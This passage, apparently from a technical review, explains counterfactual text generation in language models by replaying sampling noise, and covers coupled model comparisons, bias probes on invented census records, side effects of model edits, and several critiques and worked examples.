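Some of this follows from arithmetic. In the earlier example, where the probabilities of A and B go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.7, shared noise gives the same token 70% of the time and separate noise 46% of the time, so the first regenerated token had to match more often with shared noise. The experiment also shows that some of the advantage remains over a whole response, even though the texts drift apart and the positions shift. However, edit distance doesn't measure meaning, so a story with a new ending can score as very similar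 to the original.

An appendix separates the effect of shared noise from that of stability by repeating the test on Llama with the unstable interval sampler from the earlier four-category example. Replayed endings were again closer to the original than fresh ones, but not as close as with Gumbel-Max. So reusing noise helps even without stability.

The most similar later test, *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026), used newer models of similar or smaller size. The goal was to rewrite students' summaries to earn a chosen score while staying close to the originals. Since students wrote the summaries, there was no recorded noise to reuse, so the team inferred noise with which Llama 3.1 8B would have produced each one and reused it to generate text under a new instruction. Without extra training, this raised the average similarity to the original from 0.314 to 0.560, where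 1 means identical.

The replay depended heavily on the prompt. In a separate comparison, similarity was 0.612 when the prompt included the student's summary and 0.331 when it did not. Noise can decide between tokens with similar probabilities, but it rarely produces wording to which the network assigns a very low probability. For Qwen3-4B, the full method, which included training, stayed about as close to the original summaries as a plain request for a minimal edit (about 0.58 for both), but it reached the target score far more often.

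None of these models has more than about eight billion parameters. Chatzi and colleagues asked whether replays become more or less sensitive to an edit as models grow, and these tests do not settle the question.

### The same noise for different models

Corvelo Benz and colleagues keep the prompt and the noise fixed and change the model instead, which they call coupled generation. This might help, for example, when someone compares two models without knowing that they are identical copies. If the noise is separate, one copy will often be right where the other is wrong, and it may take many responses to see that they are equally good. Their responses match every time if they share the same noise.

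Here a single seed is enough, because all the models start from the same prompt at position one. They do need the same vocabulary. Each model's responses, taken alone, have the same distribution as before, so the expected difference in accuracy is also the same. Only the variance changes. For a given prompt, let $R$ and $R'$ be the two models' scores. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R-R')=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{coupled}}(R-R')+2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{coupled}}(R,R')$$

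If shared noise makes the models tend to be right or wrong together, the covariance is positive and coupling reduces the variance. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the models are right with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Under a stable sampler, the better model is right whenever the other is. The scores differ only 10% of the time, and the variance of the difference is 0.09. With separate noise, the variance is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. The number of samples needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so coupling reduces the number needed by about four fifths on this prompt.

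Corvelo Benz and colleagues also state the identity for prompts drawn at random. That version needs a small correction, because hard prompts make scores correlate even with separate noise, so only the covariance within each prompt counts as a gain from sharing noise. Their experiments calculate this covariance separately for each question.

They prove that coupling lowers the variance for prompts with two possible answers, and for single-token answers in general if the models are similar enough, though the proof gives no threshold for similarity. On college computer science questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, coupling reduced the number of samples needed to estimate the difference between Llama models with one and three billion parameters to within about 0.034 by 40%. For very similar models, the reduction reached 75%.

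The 75% saving is a best case. Coupling saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of pairs of Qwen models on the MMLU questions, 61% on school mathematics and 32% on programming problems. For very different models, the scores were essentially uncorrelated and coupling saved no samples. Evaluators of multiple-choice benchmarks also often take the most likely answer without sampling, so there is no sampling noise to reduce.

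If questions as well as models share a seed, the noise may favour the same letter, such as C, in every answer. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) measured how much the shares of A, B, C and D varied between passes of Qwen2.5-7B through a test. With a shared seed, the variance was 11.8 times what it was after shuffling the answers between passes; with independent draws, it was 1.03 times. The number of correct answers did not become more variable, but it still seems safer to share noise between models and draw new noise for each question.

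### When coupling changes a ranking

Many open-ended tasks have no correct answer to check, so evaluators have a judge compare two models' responses and rank the models by win-rate, the share of comparisons that each one wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that coupling can change such a ranking even with unlimited samples. In their example, three models face two equally common prompts, each with a preferred answer and a worse one. The models give the preferred answer with these probabilities:

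| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Prompt 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.695 |

Suppose two models give the preferred answer with probabilities $p$ and $p'$. With separate noise, the first model wins a comparison when it gives the preferred answer and the second doesn't, which happens with probability $p(1-p')$. With shared noise and a stable sampler, if $p > p'$, the first model wins with probability $p-p'$ and all other comparisons are ties.

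With separate noise, Model 1 beats Model 2 on prompt 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.208 and Model 3 with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. On prompt 2, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.11, so the four average 0.1545. With shared noise, the four probabilities are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.11, which average 0.0525. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives the losses in the next table.

| | Wins, separate | Losses, separate | Wins, coupled | Losses, coupled | Wins minus losses, both |
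|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1545 | 0.1470 | 0.0525 | 0.0450 | +0.0075 |
| Model 2 | 0.1568 | 0.1643 | 0.0225 | 0.0300 | −0.0075 |
| Model 3 | 0.1623 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 | 0 |

Ranking the models by wins alone gives the order 3, 2, 1 with separate noise and 1, 3, 2 with shared noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent advantage in existing evaluations may be an artefact of randomness. But ranking by wins minus losses gives 1, 3, 2 under both schemes, which is also the order of average quality. With separate noise, the win rate minus the loss rate is $p(1-p')-p'(1-p)=p-p'$, the same as with shared noise. The team notes this equality for a single prompt, and it also holds when averaged over prompts and opponents. The rankings by wins alone differ because they ignore losses and ties, and sharing the noise changes the number of ties.

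The coupled win-rate also does not always rank the best model first. Suppose one model gives the preferred answer with probability 0.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while a second model does so with probability 0.52 on both prompts and a third with probability 0.51 on both. The first model has the lowest average probability, 0.5, but the most coupled wins.

In the real comparison, GPT-4o judged responses to 500 chatbot questions, with ties allowed. With separate noise, Llama 3.1 8B and a version compressed to 8-bit numbers shared first place, with win-rates of 0.386 and 0.383. With coupling, their win-rates were 0.367 and 0.356, and the original alone ranked first. Ties between the two models rose by 24%.

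Results from the other model families don't support the conclusion that coupling revealed the damage done by compression. Qwen2.5-7B was level with its 8-bit version under separate noise and fell below it under coupling (0.315 against 0.321). One Mistral model fell below both its 8-bit and its 4-bit versions. A possible explanation is that an original model resembles each of its compressed versions more than they resemble one another, so it ties more often and wins less often. Wins minus losses would be a better check, but an imperfect one, because with more than two grades of response the difference can also depend on how the noise pairs the responses.

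## What regenerated text shows about a language model

After the stories, Chatzi and colleagues used invented census records to test whether a model tends to write better lives for some kinds of people than for others. They asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct three times each for data on 50 fictional people. Llama produced 127 people instead of 150, and 114 remained after the team removed those with an income of zero. Ministral produced 158.

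Each record began with the person's age and sex, followed by details such as citizenship, race and marital status. Occupation came near the end, then income and finally education. The team changed a person's sex, or changed their race to each of the other options in turn, then regenerated the rest of the record with the original noise.

### Direct and total effects

Changing a person's sex can affect income in two ways. The model may write a different income for the same job, or it may first write a different job. The total effect includes both, so the team measured it by regenerating everything after the changed word. For the direct effect, they kept the original occupation and the other attributes before income, and regenerated only from income onwards. Suppose a female nurse earns $60,000. If regenerating everything produces a male engineer earning $80,000, the total effect is $20,000.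 If regenerating only from income onwards produces a male nurse earning $62,000, the direct effect is $2,000.

In Llama's records, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's incomes stayed the same or rose when they became men. This was true of both effects, though the total effects varied more. Chatzi and colleagues describe the effects as moderate. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing medians would have suggested no effect.

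For race, the team scored education from 1 (high school) to 5 (a doctorate or professional degree). In Ministral's records, Native Americans and Pacific Islanders had more education on average when their race was changed to any other, while Asian Americans had less. When Asian Americans were changed to Black or African American, their occupations shifted from science and technology towards the humanities. Llama's results were similar. Some of these averages cover a few dozen people at most, because the 158 records were divided among all the races.

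Chatzi and colleagues read the results as information about the model's picture of the world, but the effects also depend on the order in which the attributes appear in the text. Income comes before education, so editing a person's education could never change the income in that record, regardless of what the model has learned about degrees and pay. Race comes after sex, so changing a person's sex from male to female can also change their race, and any resulting change in income counts towards the total effect of sex. Asking for the attributes in a different order would show how much the order matters.

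The records in one run are not independent either, because the model generates each person as the next entry in a list while the earlier entries remain in its context. Llama's 114 people come from only three lists.

### Averages do not depend on the replay

Fresh noise would have been enough to measure the average effects. One could change the sex in each record, let the model continue with new random numbers and average the resulting incomes. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that in coupled generation, sharing noise changes how outputs are paired but not the distribution of each output, and the same holds here.

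A made-up example shows what does change. Suppose the model gives men an income of $40,000, $60,000 or $80,000 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and gives women the same incomes with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. We then change the sex from male to female in many records. The last column of the table gives the number of records needed for a fixed precision, scaled so that the number for fresh noise is 100.

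| How the new income is drawn | Income falls | Income rises | Average change | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 39% | 24% | −$4,000 | 100 |
| Original noise, Gumbel-Max | 15% | 0% | −$4,000 | 27 |
| Original noise, interval sampler with incomes in order | 20% | 0% | −$4,000 | 16 |

The average change is the same in every row, but the share of men who lose income and the result for any particular man vary. So a claim such as "this man would have earned less as a woman", or "most men would have earned the same or less", depends on the sampler as well as the network. Replaying still helps with averages because fewer records are needed to measure them.

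The median income in this example is $60,000 for both sexes, but the averages differ. Comparing medians can therefore miss an effect that comparing averages would show. In the real records, a simple comparison could also mislead because men and women may differ in age, which the model writes before it writes sex.

Many of the unchanged incomes probably reflect stability. The noise is tied to particular tokens rather than to amounts. If it favoured "85", it would not favour high incomes in general, so a replay doesn't preserve someone's standing as a high earner. If a new occupation takes more tokens than the old one, the income gets noise from a different position, which may be one reason the total effects varied more.

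The rule about averages has a small exception. The team removed people with zero income, and the noise partly determined whose income was zero, so averages over the remaining people could differ slightly from what fresh noise would give.

### Changing the network instead of the text

Chatzi and colleagues suggest that replays could help people understand a model's inner workings. Replays could show how physical or social attributes depend on one another in the model's picture of the world, as in the census test. People could also measure how much each part of an output mattered for the conclusion, for example by changing one step in a written argument and checking whether the replay reaches the same answer.

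Both uses treat the network as a black box that takes in text and outputs probabilities. A replay can show that the word "female" lowered an income, but not which computations inside the network lowered it. A missing effect is also hard to interpret. If someone removes a step from an argument and the answer stays the same, the step may have been unimportant, or the model may have restated that step later.

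Ravfogel and colleagues, who presented their work at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, change the network itself. Researchers have several techniques for altering one aspect of a model's behaviour, and the team wanted to know what else these techniques alter. They tested three kinds:

- MEMIT, which edits a model's weights to replace a fact. They used it on GPT2-XL to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome and, separately, koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
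- Steering, which shifts the network's internal activations while it runs, here towards truthfulness or from male to female biographies.
- Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of following instructions. They compared Llama 3 8B with its instruction-tuned version.

For each pair of models, the team took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had the original model continue them for up to 25 tokens. They then inferred noise that would have made the original model produce each continuation, and ran the altered model with that noise. Inferring the noise takes more work than saving it, but it lets the method work on existing sentences, including ones written by people.

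Both runs in this test use the same noise, so an unaltered model would reproduce every sentence exactly, and any difference must come from the alteration. If the second run used fresh noise, the text would usually differ even without an alteration.

A perfectly targeted edit about the Louvre would leave nearly all the Wikipedia sentences unchanged. MEMIT was the most precise technique, but its edit distances were still 10–15%. In the regenerated text, instruction tuning turned an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player and a supposed director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission into a politician, although the real man was an academic. The team explains that small differences in token choice accumulate because each token affects the ones after it. The distances therefore measure how far the text drifted, and it can drift far even if the alteration changed only one early choice.

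The team also looked at sentences that the Louvre edit was supposed to change. They kept 75 in which the original model had mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the replays put the museum in Rome and 45.4% still put it in Paris. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and the founder became a pope.

The figure of 45.4% probably makes the edit look less successful than it was. The team had selected sentences that said Paris, so the inferred noise tended to favour that word, just as it favoured A in the earlier example with options A and B. The edited model would probably mention Paris less often with fresh noise. The 45.4% applies only to those 75 sentences, and estimating how often the edited model gets the location wrong in general would require new samples.

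### Is running the model again enough?

Sander Beckers of University College London argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that fresh sampling already gives the counterfactual. If a model answered $y$ to prompt $x$, and we want to know what it might have answered to a different prompt $x^*$, we can simply run it on $x^*$:

$$P^*(y^* \mid y, x, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

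The argument assumes that each token is chosen truly at random, with no hidden noise that determines the choice. The original output is then evidence only of how the model responded to the exact text it had at each step. A different prompt changes that text at every step, so none of the original choices carries over. In a medical MDP, observed outcomes can carry over, because a patient can return to the same state and receive the same treatment as in the original process.

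Computers use pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed procedure computes from a seed. Beckers considers this an irrelevant detail. If the seed depends on the time, the answer to "what if the prompt had been different?" could change if we also suppose that it was Wednesday instead of Tuesday. People who ask about a model's behaviour do not usually mean to ask about the effect of the time. The proposal also works for commercial models that give users no control over sampling.

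On this view, stability is an optional bias towards the original output. Beckers imagines a model that picks uniformly from 1,000 answers under either of two prompts. If it picks answer 1 under one prompt, stability implies that it would certainly have picked answer 1 under the other, whereas Beckers's general rule gives each answer a probability of 1 in 1,000.

Beckers argues that the bias towards similar outputs is harmful when people look for counterfactual explanations. They are looking for a small change to the prompt that substantially changes the output, and the bias makes such changes harder to find.

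But the example with 1,000 answers also gives a reason to replay the noise. The new prompt left the probabilities unchanged, yet running the model again would give a different answer 99.9% of the time. Someone looking for an explanation could easily conclude that the new prompt caused the difference. Replaying the noise avoids this mistake, because the answer stays the same when the probabilities do. One could also avoid it without a replay, by running the original prompt several more times and comparing its answers with those from the new prompt.

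Another odd consequence of Beckers's rule is that adding a single space to the prompt makes the original answer irrelevant to the counterfactual one, even though the two are certain to be the same if the prompt is unchanged.

For people who want stability, Beckers proposes ruling out the answers that stability forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This avoids the unexplained shift in the three-state example of Lally and colleagues, but the results no longer average out to the model's probabilities. Take A and B again, with probabilities that change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.7. If the original was A, stability allows both answers, so A keeps its ordinary probability of 0.3. If the original was B, it has to stay B. Overall, A comes up in 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of cases, instead of the 0.3 that the model gives and Gumbel-Max reproduces.

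Chatzi and colleagues partly agree with the criticism. They write that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that knowledge of the subject should justify it. McNichols and colleagues go further and make closeness adjustable, by multiplying the noise by a number $\beta$ before adding it to the scores. Larger values keep the text closer to the original because they give the network's own scores less weight relative to the noise. Only the ranking of the totals matters, so multiplying the noise by $\beta$ has the same effect as dividing the network's scores by $\beta$, which is what raising the temperature does.

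Beckers also objects that the Gumbel-Max approach swaps in a new sampler and still treats the result as the same model. This objection doesn't apply to systems that use PyTorch's standard sampler, which already has the Gumbel-Max form. What such a system would have produced in a particular run matters when someone wants to edit part of a story and keep the rest, or to check whether a change had any effect. Beckers's simpler method is enough for questions about the model's general behaviour.

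### Carrying over meaning instead of tokens

The abstract counterfactuals of Pona and colleagues carry over the meaning of an action instead of its token. For example, a player who hid from a bear is likely to stay cautious when the bear is replaced by a lion.

The method first labels the observed action, here as cautious, and infers the noise behind that label. It uses this noise to work out the label in the new scene, then picks an action that fits the new label, weighting the candidates by the model's probabilities. If two cautious actions have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, it picks the first three times as often. A person can define the labels in advance, or another language model can propose them. The method needs only samples from the model, so it works without access to the sampler.

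One test used GPT2-XL and 250 short biographies. The team steered the model from male to female biographies, as Ravfogel and colleagues had done, and checked whether the most likely profession changed. In another test, they used Reddit comments as prompts, replaced the last token of each, and checked whether the emotion of the continuation changed. The table shows how often the label changed when the team defined the labels in advance.

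| Test | Model | Abstract counterfactuals | Token replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | GPT2-XL | 4% | 40% |
| Emotion | GPT2-XL | 2% | 32% |
| Emotion | Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 37% |

When a language model proposed the labels, the gaps were smaller but in the same direction. For example, the label for emotion in Llama changed in 41% of cases with the new method and in 67% with token replay.

The method is designed to preserve the label, so these results show that it works as intended, but they don't show that a steered model would have kept the same profession. Ravfogel and colleagues considered a change of profession a side effect worth detecting, and a method that keeps the profession fixed would make that side effect harder to see in any single biography.

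Pona and colleagues require that counterfactuals, on average, match what the model would ordinarily produce after the same change, and they prove that theirs do. If steering makes nurses more common overall, the counterfactuals must show the same increase on average. The choice of label affects only which biographies are paired with each other.

### An agent and its surroundings

When a model acts on the world, some of the randomness comes from outside the computer that runs it. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Amirmohammad Farzaneh, Salvatore D'Oro and Osvaldo Simeone study a mobile network operator who asks an agent to configure a 5G base station. The agent, Llama 3 8B-Instruct, turns the request into settings, the network returns measurements of speed and delay, and the agent writes a report. The operator may then wonder what the agent would have reported if the request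 had been different.

The agent's noise is recorded but the network's is not, so the team used a simplified simulator of the network to train a neural network to infer the missing noise from the settings and measurements. To answer the operator's question, they rerun the agent with the new request and its original noise, run the simulator with the new settings and the inferred noise, and have the agent write a new report.

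The "real" network in the experiments was a more detailed simulation, so the team could check the answers by rerunning it with the new request and the same random seed. They generated 300 pairs of requests and compared their method with two kinds of fresh run on 100 test cases. The errors in the table are average absolute differences from the true counterfactual measurements.

| Method | Error in speed | Error in delay | Report closest to the truth |
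|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with inferred noise | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92% |
| Fresh run on the "real" network | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Fresh run on the simplified simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0% |

GPT-4 judged which report was closest. The replay did better than a fresh run on the "real" network despite using a cruder simulator, so knowing the conditions of the original episode helped more than having an exact model of the network.

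Because the inferred noise is uncertain, the team also generates several possible reports. It keeps those that score well and differ from the ones already kept, and stops once one is good enough. It sets the thresholds using 150 cases with known answers, which guarantees with high probability that the share of new cases without an adequate report stays below a chosen limit.

The guarantee requires true counterfactuals for all 150 of those cases and new cases that resemble them. The team could get the true counterfactuals only because it could restart its "real" network from the same seed. The operator of a physical network can't rerun last Tuesday's traffic with different settings, just as the clinician can't rerun the patient's week, and so would have no known answers for setting the thresholds.
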